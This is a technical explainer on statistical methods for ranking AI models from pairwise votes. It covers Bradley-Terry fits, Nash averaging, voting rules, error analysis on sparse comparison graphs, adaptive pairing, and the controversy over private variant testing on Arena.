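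Nash averaging scores AI models using a game in which two players each choose a mix of models. A player's payoff is the average log-odds that a model from their mix beats a model from the other player's. The method finds a mix that no other mix can beat on average, which is a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, it uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly across the models. Each model's score is its average log-odds against that mix.

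In the cycle of 60% wins, each model has a third of the weight and all three tie. If a copy of C joins, C and its copy split C's third and the tie remains. When strengths do explain the results, the strongest model has all the weight, and every other model's score is its gap to that model. In the first worked example, A would score 0 Elo points, B −120 and C −361.

Nash averaging ranks F first, unlike the Bradley-Terry fit, because F beats both of its opponents. It gives F all the weight, so only contests against F count. G scores −35 and H scores −70, which puts G only 35 points ahead of H even though G beats H nine times in ten.

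A few votes between two models can also sharply change a third model's score. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins slightly more than half its matches against A, all three models get the same score. If A wins slightly more than half, B's score falls about 260 points below the other two.

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to 20 entrants on 54 Atari games, and a human player tied with the best AI agents. They think earlier claims of better-than-human performance arose because the collection had too many games that suited the agents. Lanctot and colleagues object that the method can base its results on a few tasks and ignore the rest, and that the results can depend heavily on which agents take part. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback, that users cannot choose the weights themselves.

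### Rankings from voting theory

Lanctot and colleagues instead propose Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each task as a voter that ranks the models and combines the rankings with a voting rule. The tasks need no common scale, so an evaluation can include both race times and judges' scores. The evaluator can also choose how much each task counts.

Voting theorists have worked out which rules have which properties. Three of these matter most for a leaderboard:

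- Condorcet consistency, meaning that a model that beats every other model head to head comes first;
- clone consistency, meaning that near-duplicates do not change the ranking;
- population consistency, meaning that if two separate sets of tasks agree on a winner, the combined set does too.

| Voting rule | Condorcet | Clones | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | no | no | yes |
| Copeland | yes | no | no |
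| Kemeny-Young | yes | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | no |
| Schulze | yes | yes | no |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes |

No rule that always picks a definite winner can have both Condorcet and population consistency. Maximal lotteries avoid this limit by returning probabilities. The method is closely related to Nash averaging and finds a mix of models that no other mix beats, but it uses the margin of votes between two models where Nash averaging uses the log-odds.

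To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and apply the rule again to the rest. This ranks F first, G second and H third. The three models in the cycle of 60% wins would finish as one tied group, so the ranking would show the cycle, which a list of strengths would hide. Their approach also predicted the results of a complex seven-player game better than Elo did.

These rules compare models pair by pair, which is their main drawback for a leaderboard like Arena's. If two models have never met, their margin is zero, and the rule would treat them as equal even if results against shared opponents show that one is much stronger. Nash averaging has a similar problem because it needs log-odds for every pairing. Both methods avoid the additivity assumption but lose the adjustment for opponents that depends on it.

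### Separate strengths for different requests

Another option is to keep the Bradley-Terry formula and fit it separately to different kinds of voters or requests. Fang and colleagues describe a mixture version:

P(A beats B) = sum over groups g of (share of group g) × P(A beats B under the strengths for g)

Additivity can hold within each group of votes but fail when the groups are combined, as it did for the divided voters above. The groups are hard to find because nobody labels a vote with the voter's tastes or the skill that the request tests.

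Subject labels are a poor guide to how models' strengths vary. In *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026) fitted separate strengths for the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and for the categories in two other tests. These predicted results on new questions only slightly better than a single set of strengths did, and on MMLU they did worse. Two chemistry questions may have little in common if one requires interpreting laboratory data and the other requires a design that meets several constraints.

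Wu and colleagues instead grouped requests by both their text and the results of model comparisons on them. A request can belong partly to several groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry strengths. They used 30 groups and derived seven comparisons per request from models' scores on three benchmarks. Before predicting results on a new request, they could also use one comparison between two models on it.

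The table shows the reduction in prediction error compared with one set of strengths.

| Benchmark | Groups by text only | Groups by text and results | Text and results, plus one comparison on the new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | 10.45% | 11.55% | 26.15% |
| RouterBench | 6.84% | 8.25% | 31.05% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 0.66% | 1.25% | 21.04% |

Most of the gain came from the extra comparison. Without it, the new groups were only slightly better than groups based on the text. Wu and colleagues' headline result is that the method beat human subject labels by an average of 17.64 percentage points. The extra comparison favours the method there too, because the predictions based on those labels did not use one.

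The results show that the models' relative strengths vary from request to request, but the text of a request reveals only part of that variation. A company that chooses a model for each request could run the extra comparison, but someone choosing a chatbot from a leaderboard would not have one.

### How far real results depart from additivity

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry formula on eight sets of records, seven from games and one from Arena. They split each set in half, estimated strengths from one half, and used those strengths to build two extra terms for the formula. If the formula were right, these terms would not improve the fit to the other half by more than chance would.

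The formula failed in all seven games: renju (a board game), chess, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Go and Hearthstone. In each game the chance of seeing so large an improvement by luck was below one in 10,000.

The results for Arena, with 129 AI models and 1.49 million votes, were less clear-cut. The first pair of extra terms revealed no departure from the formula in either Arena or Hearthstone. Tang and colleagues then added terms that could represent cycles, which improved the Arena fit by an amount that would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 times if the formula held. A further test that allows pairings to depend on earlier results rejected the formula for Arena much more strongly. But it used running Elo ratings, so it may also have picked up changes in strength over time.

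With so many votes, a test can detect a departure from the single-strength model that is too small to matter. To judge the size of the departure, Tang and colleagues compared how well different methods predicted each result from earlier results. One method gave each competitor several numbers, as multidimensional Elo does, and another kept a separate win rate for each pairing. In the table, lower losses are better, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693.

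| Records | Average games per competitor | Elo | Several numbers per competitor | Separate rate for each pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 52 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Hearthstone's competitors are 27 types of card deck with thousands of games each, and the richer methods predicted better there. Arena has even more votes per model, but the richer methods predicted no better. Even when fitted to all the votes, the best fit with several numbers per model was barely better than the best fit with one. The Arena votes did depart from additivity, but only slightly on average.

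This does not contradict Wu and colleagues. Arena's overall votes mix many kinds of request, so a model's advantage on one kind can offset its weakness on another. A single strength can therefore predict the average vote well but still be a poor guide to how a model does on a particular kind of request.

Direct tests of transitivity are harder to run. Tang and colleagues note that in most real records, most pairs have never faced each other. Fang and colleagues point to work by Makur and Singh (2025) on testing strong stochastic transitivity.

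Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, compared all 190 pairs of 20 AI models on 80 questions in eight categories, so no pairing was missing. They repeated this with four rewordings of each question, which gave 400 complete comparison graphs for each of two AI judges, GPT-5 and M-Prometheus-14B. Graphs with more cycles tended to give rankings further from Arena's.

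Huang and colleagues checked each category for signs that the Bradley-Terry formula did not fit.

| Judge | Formula probably wrong | Formula possibly wrong | No strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 categories | 2 categories | 4 categories |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 0 categories | 3 categories | 5 categories |

On comparisons they had held back, the formula still predicted slightly better than each pairing's raw win rate, for both judges. They then kept only the half of the graphs with the fewest cycles. This removed the two "probably wrong" verdicts and, averaged over the categories, brought the rankings closer to Arena's. But discarding the graphs with the most cycles is bound to make the rest look more additive. Arena's ranking also comes from a single-strength fit, so agreement with it is not evidence that a single scale is right.

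### Why a wrong formula can predict better

Supporters of a single strength can accept that additivity is false and still defend the formula. A more flexible method would have less prediction error if its settings were the best possible, but it adds more error when those settings must be learned from limited data. With few games per competitor, the error from learning the settings is the larger of the two, so the single-strength formula can predict better.

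For Elo, Tang and colleagues show that the average extra prediction error per game from having to learn the ratings is at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of competitors and T the number of games. The square root is about 0.20 for the tennis records and 0.009 for Arena's. In simulations where the Bradley-Terry formula was false, Elo predicted better when data were scarce, and the richer methods could predict better once data were plentiful. In the real records, the richer methods did poorly below roughly 2,000 games per competitor.

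Whether to use multidimensional ratings therefore depends on the leaderboard. A new site with a few hundred votes per model has little to gain from them. Arena has enough votes to fit them, but they did not help in the records that Tang and colleagues studied.

Predictions that are good on average can still be wrong for particular pairings, such as F against G. A leaderboard could help readers spot these errors by publishing the head-to-head record of any two models that have met often, next to the gap between their fitted strengths.

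### Strengths that change over time

A single strength can also fail to describe a model if the model, its users or the way a company runs it changes. On 12 July 2026, Arena restarted the vote count for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards, counting only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog. In August, it changed the scores of two versions of an image model, Cosmos3-Super, to reflect the developer's own service instead of a third party's.

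Restarting a count removes votes that may describe a different system, but it also discards evidence. Fang and colleagues mention letting each strength vary smoothly with time, u(t), instead. This uses all the votes but adds more numbers to fit, and it suits gradual changes better than sudden ones. A restart works for a sudden change only if the operator knows when it happened.

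## What missing pairings cost in precision

If additivity holds and each AI model's strength stays constant, missing pairings affect how many votes the fit needs to get close to the ranking it approaches as votes accumulate. They don't change that ranking unless they split the models into groups that never face each other.

### When the fit has no answer

A maximum likelihood fit does not always exist. In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford proved that a unique, finite set of best strengths exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every model to every other (recounted in Han, Luo and Xu, 2026, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*). The worked example from the start meets this condition. C never beat A, but it beat B, and B beat A.

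GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches in *Age of LLM*, which breaks the condition because no chain of wins leads from another model to GPT-5.5. The fit has to make expected wins equal actual wins, so GPT-5.5 needs a 100% chance of winning each match. The formula gives that only for an infinite gap in strength, so raising GPT-5.5's strength always improves the fit.

Software may still report a score for an unbeaten model. With the opponents' strengths held at 1, each round of Zermelo's update adds 1 to the model's strength. The model leads its opponents by about 800 Elo points after 100 rounds and 1,200 after 1,000, so its score depends on when the program stops. A single loss makes the estimate finite. Seven wins and one loss against these opponents give odds of 7 to 1, or a lead of 338 points.

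A different failure occurs when two groups of systems have never played each other. Suppose A beat B in 40 of 60 contests, C beat D in 40 of 60, and nobody else played. A leads B and C leads D by 120 points each, but any gap between A and C fits the record equally well. Zermelo's update, starting from equal strengths, would put A and C in a tie for first place solely because of those starting values.

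### What a penalty adds

Analysts can avoid both failures by adding a penalty on large strengths, so that the fit minimises

misfit to the votes + λ × (sum of the squared strengths)

*DSArena* (2026), which ranks language models as data-science agents, uses this type of penalty (a "ridge" penalty) with λ = 0.5. Its 2,038 human votes cover all 66 pairings among 12 models.

A penalty is equivalent to a prior, an assumption about the strengths made before seeing any votes. In the formula above, λ = 0.5 amounts to assuming that strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 174 Elo points. With little data, that assumption can determine the score. If one model wins all seven of its contests against another, it leads by 325 points with λ at 0.5 and by 630 with λ at 0.05. Under the heavier penalty, it would need 70 straight wins to lead by 630.

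The penalty has little effect when there are many votes. If DSArena's votes were split evenly among the pairings of 12 closely matched models, about 31 votes each, a penalty of this size would shrink the gaps between their scores by roughly 1%.

If no model in one group has been compared with a model in the other, the penalty sets each group's average strength to zero, which treats the two groups as equally good on average. That could be badly wrong if one group holds this year's leading models and the other holds small models from 2023, and no number of votes within the groups would correct it.

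### Votes as resistors

When the fit does exist, an electrical circuit gives a good picture of its errors. Put a resistor between every two models that have met, with

resistance = 1 / (n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of votes and p is the chance that one model beats the other. This is the variance (the squared standard error) of the log-odds estimated from those votes alone. The share of wins in n votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. A small change in the share moves the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the variance of the log-odds is p(1 − p)/n divided by (p(1 − p))², which simplifies to the formula above.

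The effective resistance between two models is the resistance of a single resistor that could replace the whole network between them. With enough votes, the square root of the effective resistance is approximately the standard error of the gap between the models' fitted strengths. Multiplying this standard error by 174 converts it to Elo points.

In a chain, resistances add. A's gap to C is the sum of two independently measured gaps, and the variances of independent errors add. When two separate paths join the same models, the fit combines two independent estimates, giving the more precise one more weight, and the combined resistance R follows the rule for parallel resistors:

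1/R = 1/R1 + 1/R2

The worked example has only one path between any two models.

| Pairing | Votes | Resistance | Standard error in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 0.075 | 48 |
| B and C | 240 | 0.026 | 28 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.101 | 55 |

The 95% interval for A's lead over C therefore runs from about 253 to 469 points, which corresponds to A winning between 81% and 94% of their contests. Three quarters of the variance comes from the 60 votes between A and B.

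Suppose the platform can collect 60 more votes, and the results come out as the strengths predict. The new standard errors depend on which pairing gets the votes:

| Pairing that gets 60 more votes | A–B error | B–C error | A–C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 28 | 55 |
| A and C | 40 | 27 | 44 |
| A and B | 34 | 28 | 44 |
| B and C | 48 | 25 | 54 |

Sixty more votes between A and B would help the A–C estimate as much as 60 direct votes between A and C. A would win eight in nine of its contests with C, so each result is fairly predictable and carries less than half as much information as a result between A and B. (Direct votes have another use, since only they could show that additivity fails for these three models.)

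Extra votes on any pairing never increase the effective resistance between any two models, a result known in circuit theory as Rayleigh's monotonicity law. But votes on pairings far from the weak part of the path between two models reduce that resistance only slightly.

In a well-connected field, whether two particular models have met hardly affects how precisely they can be compared. Han and colleagues prove that, if no pair meets more than once, the resistance between two models is close to 1/d1 + 1/d2, where d1 and d2 are the number of opponents each has faced. Here each vote counts as one unit of conductance, without the factor p(1 − p). If both models have faced 1,000 opponents, one direct contest lowers the resistance by about 0.2%.

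By the same reasoning, Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes for a new model is less worrying than the resulting two or three votes per opponent might suggest. If the opponents are evenly matched with the new model and their own strengths are already well measured, the standard error of the new model's rating is about 11 points, whether the votes come from three opponents or 400. If the new model beats its opponents 90% of the time, the standard error rises to about 18 points. Both figures are larger than the seven points that separated first and second place on the text leaderboard in November 2026.

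### A thin link between two groups

A bottleneck in the comparison graph makes comparisons across it imprecise. Suppose two groups of models each have millions of internal votes but are connected only by 50 votes between one model from each group. If those two models are evenly matched, the resistance of the link is 1/(50 × 0.25) = 0.08, and the standard error of the offset between the groups is 49 points. More votes within either group can't reduce this error, because every path between the groups crosses the link.

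The platform would need about 1,200 votes between the groups to reduce the error to 10 points. If one side wins 90% of the votes between the groups, 50 such votes leave an error of 82 points.

An error in the offset between groups is easy to miss because the order within each group can still be almost perfect. If the models in each group are 10 points apart, an offset error of 49 points moves every model in one group past about five models in the other, all in the same direction.

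*RSI Arena* (2026) used two voting sites linked by a single model, NVIDIA Instruct. The first site ran for four days at the COLM 2026 conference and online, and had 1,291 usable votes after filtering. The organisers then opened a second site, with a separate database, for ten newer models. Any comparison between models that appeared on different sites has to go through NVIDIA Instruct, so the variances of the two models' estimated gaps to it add together. Giving the shared model more contests is a sensible way to strengthen such a link, and on the first site the organisers reserved a fixed share of contests for it, reaching 20% on the last day. Comparisons across the sites also assume that NVIDIA Instruct was equally strong with both sets of voters.

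### From complete graphs to uneven ones

The resistor analogy is reliable when the number of models is fixed and the votes on every link keep growing. On a leaderboard, new models arrive along with new votes, each model adds another unknown strength, and most pairings still have no votes. Statisticians have therefore asked whether the largest error over all pairs still shrinks towards zero as the number of models, n, also grows.

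Simons and Yao showed in 1999 that on a complete graph, where every pair of models meets, the largest error in the estimated strengths shrinks to zero as the number of models, n, grows. Later work extended this result to some densely connected graphs. In 2020, Ruijian Han and co-authors proved it for sparse random graphs, in which each pair meets with the same small probability, provided that models have at least (log n)³ opponents on average. In 2022, Chen, Gao and Zhang reduced this requirement to a constant times log n, which is the best possible rate because a random graph with fewer links is likely to split into disconnected groups.

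For 427 models, log n is about 6 and (log n)³ is about 222. These are growth rates with unspecified constants, so Arena can't use them to determine how many opponents each model needs. They do show that a sparse schedule can work well if it is random.

Real schedules are not random in this sense. Fang and colleagues point out that equal meeting probabilities rule out clusters and very uneven numbers of opponents, both of which are common in real networks. Theorists looking at uneven schedules at first measured connection with the spectral gap. To define it, give every model a number x so that the numbers average zero and their squares add up to one. The spectral gap λ is the smallest value that

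sum over all pairings of (number of votes) × (difference in x)²

can then take. It is zero when the graph is in separate pieces. For 40 models in a balanced round robin with 100 votes per pairing, it is 4,000. For the same 40 models in two groups of 20, with 100 votes on each pairing inside a group and a total of 50 votes spread across the pairings between groups, it is 5.

The spectral gap is one number for the whole comparison graph, although some score differences between systems may be easy to estimate and others hard. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) argues that bounds based on spectral gaps mostly fail to give the correct error rates, and it uses effective resistance instead. But its main theorem requires an extra condition on the graph that can be hard to check for a given schedule.

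Han, Luo and Xu removed that condition in October 2026. Their bound holds for any schedule fixed in advance and has a term for each measure of connection:

error in the gap between i and j ≤ constant × ( √(R × log n) + (log n)²/λ )

where R is the effective resistance between i and j. The resistance term is the ordinary sampling noise for that pair. The spectral-gap term is the same for every pair and covers what the resistor picture leaves out, which arises because win probabilities are not a straight-line function of strength. The theorem assumes that true strengths stay within a bounded range and that λ grows faster than (log n)². The bound then holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − 1/n² when n is large.

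The theorem allows some models to have far more votes than others, which suits leaderboards. It also requires far fewer votes than some earlier results. For one very uneven schedule, an earlier theorem required the votes per pairing to grow at least as fast as n⁴(log n)², while the new one requires only growth faster than (log n)².

The proof starts from the true strengths and takes one step of the Newton-Raphson method. The error after that step is a weighted sum of the random errors in the votes, and its variance is the effective resistance. Han and colleagues then show that the final fit is close to the result of that step.

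#### What the bound leaves open

The bound's constant is unspecified, so it does not give a margin of error in Elo points. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Han and colleagues illustrate this with men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, where 1,076 players played 124,005 matches and about 89% of the possible pairings never took place. They fitted strengths to the real results, treated the fitted strengths as the true ones, and simulated new results on the same schedule.

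| Measure | Tennis network |
|---|---|
| Matches per player | 21 to 1,503, median 146 |
| Standard error of a gap, all pairs | 16 to 111 Elo points |
| Standard error of a gap, middle 90% of pairs | 26 to 78 Elo points |

With a constant of one, the spectral-gap term alone would exceed 4,000 Elo points. Yet for nine pairs examined closely, four of which had never played each other, the part of the error outside the resistor picture averaged 2% to 10% of the standard error. The 95% intervals for these pairs contained the true gap 93.6% to 96.4% of the time. This is good evidence that resistances give sound error estimates on a patchy schedule, but only when the Bradley-Terry formula holds, because the simulation drew its results from that formula.

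An error that shrinks as the field grows may still be large in a field of realistic size. In simulations with random sparse schedules and at most one contest per pair, the worst error in log-odds over all pairs fell from 4.08 with 2,048 models to 2.31 with 16,384. An error of 2.31 is still about 400 Elo points, though this is the worst of 134 million pairs.

A less obvious problem is that the fitted gap between heavily compared models can be biased. Han and colleagues, with help from GPT-6, found an example with n models, in which two hubs each meet every non-hub model L times and no other pairs meet. One hub beats the non-hub models two times in three, and the other loses to them two times in three. The fitted gap between the hubs equals the true gap, plus random noise of typical size 3/√((n − 2)L), plus a bias of about 3/(4L).

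With 2,048 models and L = 20, the noise is under 3 Elo points and the bias is about 6.5. Each hub has nearly 41,000 votes, but each of the other models has only 40, and the errors in their estimated strengths make the estimated gap between the hubs too large. Adding more models with 40 votes each reduces the noise but not the bias.

Uneven pairing can also make confidence intervals less reliable. In a simulated field of 8,192 models, Han and colleagues raised the chance that 20 chosen models would meet any given opponent from under 1% to 80%. The average error in the estimated gaps among those 20 fell from 59 to 7 Elo points, but their 95% intervals contained the true values much less often, while coverage for the other models stayed close to 95%. The researchers conclude that pairs of heavily compared models may need a correction for bias, which they leave to future work. This matters for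 leaderboards because the leading models, which readers care about most, are often the most heavily compared.

The theorem also assumes that the schedule is fixed in advance and that votes are independent. It therefore doesn't cover platforms that choose new pairings based on earlier results, as many do to reduce the number of votes they need.

### Choosing pairings for information

A vote gives the most information about the gap between two models when they are evenly matched, because that information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first model wins.

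| True gap in Elo points | Stronger model's chance of winning | Votes worth 100 even-match votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 64% | 109 |
| 200 | 76% | 137 |
| 400 | 91% | 303 |
| 800 | 99% | 2,550 |

Pairing models whose ratings differ by up to 100 points barely reduces precision, so a platform gains little from matching them more closely. Avoiding contests between the best and worst models improves precision much more.

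In its 2024 paper, LMSYS tested the rule described earlier, which picks the pairing whose confidence interval would shrink most with one more vote. It fitted strengths to 213,576 real votes and used those strengths to simulate new votes. To estimate the win rates of all pairings to a precision of 0.2, random pairing needed 6,800 votes and the rule needed 4,400. To estimate the strengths to a precision of 0.3, random pairing needed 17,200 votes and the rule needed 16,400, a saving of 5%. The saving is smaller for strengths because the rule is designed to estimate each pairing's own win rate, while a Bradley-Terry fit already combines information across pairings.

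Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, designed a schedule around the fit itself. Their platform inserts contests into two consumer apps, one for chatting with fictional characters and one for practical tasks, and had 501,003 usable comparisons of 49 models by July 2025. A new model first goes through placement matches, which work like a binary search:

1. The new model plays a set number of contests against the model in the middle of the ranking.
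2. If it wins more than it loses, it next plays the middle model of the upper half, and otherwise that of the lower half.
3. The search stops when the win rate is close to 50% or fewer than three models remain in the range.

With 49 models this takes about five rounds. The result is rough because Wang and colleagues used only ten contests per round in their simulations. A model that truly wins 60% of the time would lose more contests than it won in about one round in six, and the search would then move in the wrong direction. But placement only has to find a starting point, and later votes can move the model.

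After placement, the platform uses proximity sampling, which pairs a model only with others whose ratings lie within a threshold and favours pairs with few votes. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models and summed the variances of their scores. With the better thresholds, this total was 37.19% lower than under random pairing for 10,000 contests and 31.65% lower for 1,000,000. Random pairing would need about 59% more contests to match the first result and 46% more to match the second.

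If the threshold is too small, distant models are connected only through long chains of comparisons. If 100 models are spaced 10 points apart and each meets only models within 100 points, the path from the top model to the bottom one has at least ten links, and their resistances add up. In the simulations, the total variance fell at first as the threshold increased, then rose as lopsided contests used up votes. A threshold of about 150 points recovered the true ratings best.

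A replay of real data gave a smaller gain. Wang and colleagues took 1,093,875 Arena votes without ties, set initial scores from the oldest fifth, and added later votes either in their original order or only from pairs that met the threshold (proximity sampling). Proximity sampling did worse than the original order until the threshold reached about 250 points. At its better settings, it came within 3.07 points of the reference scores using 65.67% of the votes, while the original order needed more than 75.03% to come within 3.00. The reference scores came from the same full set of votes, so the replay measures how quickly a subset reproduces the full result, which is easier than recovering true strengths.

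Requiring a minimum number of contests between models that the sampler paired made the scores less accurate, because the dataset often had too few close pairs and the sampler had to fill the quota with lopsided ones.

Proximity sampling relies more on additivity than random pairing does. Models with very different ratings are almost never compared directly, so the estimated gap between them is a sum of many gaps between neighbouring models, and there are few direct results to reveal an error. Arena's reweighting also removes some of the precision gained from proximity sampling, because it gives less weight to votes from frequently sampled pairings.

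A developer testing whether a new version of a model beats the old one faces a similar choice. If additivity holds and the other models' strengths are known, votes against equally strong opponents are as informative as direct votes against the old version. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) simulated what happens if additivity fails. Its formula, fitted to a 2024 log of Arena votes, multiplies the gap between two versions of the same model by 1.37 when they meet directly, and uses smaller multipliers for different sizes of a model and for models from one lab. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in the new model's estimated win rate against its relative.

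| Votes on the new model | Spread over unrelated opponents | All against its relative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

With plain Bradley-Terry scores, the error from indirect votes stops falling at about 2.5 points, because the multiplier can't be estimated from those votes. The simulation assumes the fitted formula is right, as the paper notes. Across a whole leaderboard, designing the schedule around the multipliers would save only about 2.5% of the votes.

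Some designs prioritise the order of the models over the size of the gaps between them. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) treats each pairing as a test of which model is better, and chooses the request as well as the pair. RSI Arena took a similar approach. On its second site it first drew pairs at random, then favoured models with close ratings, and later gave half of all contests to the three models ranked third to fifth. A schedule like this helps settle the uncertain ranks but leaves the other ratings less precise.

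### Votes on retired models

Arena regularly withdraws models from its contests. Its policy allows this when the public can no longer access a model, when a newer model in the same series exists, or when several companies offer models that are cheaper and score strictly better. Withdrawn models collect no more votes, and some disappear from the published table, but Arena keeps their old votes in the fit.

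On 5 August 2025, Arena began to include votes comparing a hidden model with a visible one in its published totals. It explained that these votes still carry information about the visible model, so they reduce the variance of its score. Only the totals changed, because the score calculation already used the votes.

In the circuit, a retired model is a junction that other models' paths run through. If B in the worked example retired and Arena deleted its votes, A and C would have no path between them, and the fit could not compare them. Suppose instead that two current models have 100 direct votes between them and 500 votes each against a retired model, and that all three are evenly matched. The standard error of the gap between the two current models is 19 points with the retired model's votes and 35 points without them.

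Retiring a model limits precision even if its old votes are kept, because no new votes can strengthen the link it provides between other models. Models that arrive later can be compared with it only through models that faced it before it retired. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena's withdrawals make its rankings unreliable, and reports that Arena withdrew many models without telling their developers. Old votes also reflect the requests and tastes of the people who used the site at the time. If those have changed, a path through a retired model adds bias as well as precision, and the standard error reflects only the precision.

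## Who chooses the pairings and the entrants

More votes reduce random error, but not bias from the choice of contests or models. The platform chooses which models meet, and developers choose which models to enter. A Bradley-Terry fit can account for a platform favouring some pairings if every result counts, but not for developers choosing which results count after seeing them.

### When a lopsided schedule does no harm

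Suppose a platform looks at all earlier votes before picking each pair, as the early Arena did when it favoured evenly matched models. The probability of the whole record is then

product over contests t of P(pair at t, given earlier votes) × P(result at t, given the two strengths)

The first factor does not contain the unknown strengths, so, as mentioned earlier, it has no effect on which strengths fit best.

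Individual scores can still be slightly biased. Suppose many models each have a 50% chance of winning any contest, and a platform drops any model that loses its first contest but gives the others a second. Half the models finish with a win rate of 0%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with 100%, which averages 37.5%, even though the models together win half of all contests. The average is too low because models that lose their first contest have no chance to recover. This bias fades as each model collects more votes.

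Withheld results cause a worse problem. Suppose a developer privately tests two identical copies of a model, each in 100 contests against equally strong opponents, then publishes the copy with the better record while the platform discards the other copy's votes. The published score will be about 20 Elo points too high on average. Reweighting can't fix this, because weights correct for how often pairs met, not for missing results.

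### How Arena draws its pairs

Under Arena's current policy, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for user experience. At least 20% of contests must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. The version of 30 April 2026 gave one example of an adjustment, drawing new and leading public models more often. The current version omits the example but does not rule out the practice.

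An earlier version of the policy, which LMArena (2025) published on 27 May of that year, set exact sampling weights. A new model had a weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, and then a weight of 1. The ten highest-scoring models had a weight of 3. If the site had 5 new models, 10 leading models and 45 others, the weights would add up to 100. Since each contest has two places, a new model would appear in about 10% of contests, a leading model in 6% and any other model in 2%.

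These rules use vote counts and scores, so they don't distort the ranking if additivity holds and the record includes the votes behind those counts and scores. If additivity fails, the schedule of pairings can change the order of the models. Arena's July 2025 reweighting addresses this problem.

### Private testing before Llama 4

Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that a few large companies had used this to improve their scores. Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, led the study with researchers from several universities and the Allen Institute for AI. Cohere enters its own models on Arena, and the study began because the company suspected that Arena was showing them too rarely.

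Arena removes private models from the data it publishes, so the researchers had to find them on the site. Between January and March 2025 they ran an automated browser through 5,864 contests, about 150 a day, and asked each model to identify itself. Arena discards votes from chats in which a model reveals its identity. To further limit any effect on the rankings, the researchers followed up with a trivial question and always voted for a tie.

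"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image inputs, for a total of 43. The paper found none from academic labs. According to the abstract of its conference version, one provider tested 27 variants and then made one public, which took second place.

The counts are approximate because they rely on each model's answers about its identity. Some models that identified themselves as ChatGPT were LMArena's own experimental systems for passing requests to other models. The researchers caught these but could not identify 14 other models. A large error in Meta's count is unlikely because many of its models identified themselves dozens of times. That count may be higher than usual, though, because the period coincided with the Llama 4 launch.

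### How many points private testing can add

In the simplest case, a developer tests identical copies of one model and publishes only the highest score. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score after n votes is about 347/√n Elo points, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. On average, the highest of 50 scores is 2.25 standard errors too high. The table shows the expected excess in Elo points by number of copies and votes.

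| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates a gain of 17.7 points from 50 identical copies and 3,000 votes, using a simpler formula that overstates it. Arena replied that its own simulation of the same case showed a gain of about 11 points, so the two sides roughly agree about identical copies. Arena calls the effect minimal, but both estimates exceed the top text model's seven-point lead in November 2026.

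The paper's headline figures are much larger because its main simulation gave the variants different true strengths. The gain is about 50 points from testing 20 variants in the text, but about 100 points from testing 10 in a summary box. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the result depends on the spread of strengths, which the researchers chose themselves. Arena also argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between models, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

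The second objection is largely right. If a developer has 50 variants whose true strengths vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes, the top scorer would be about 47 points above the developer's average variant. About 43 of those points would come from real differences in strength and 4 from luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain in this case at about 56 points and treats all of it as bias.

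The practice may still be unfair. In another of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can test several variants and pick the best. The published score may be accurate, but the stronger family's developer had to guess which of its own variants voters would like. Arena's voters do prefer the chosen variant, but it may not be better for other uses.

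*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) quotes an early response in which Arena said it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison, a software developer and blogger, replied that this misses the point, because the developer picks that model after seeing all the scores. He asked for a note beside each top score stating how many variants the company had tested and how they scored.

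### What Cohere's own entries showed

The researchers also tried the strategy on Arena in March 2025, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

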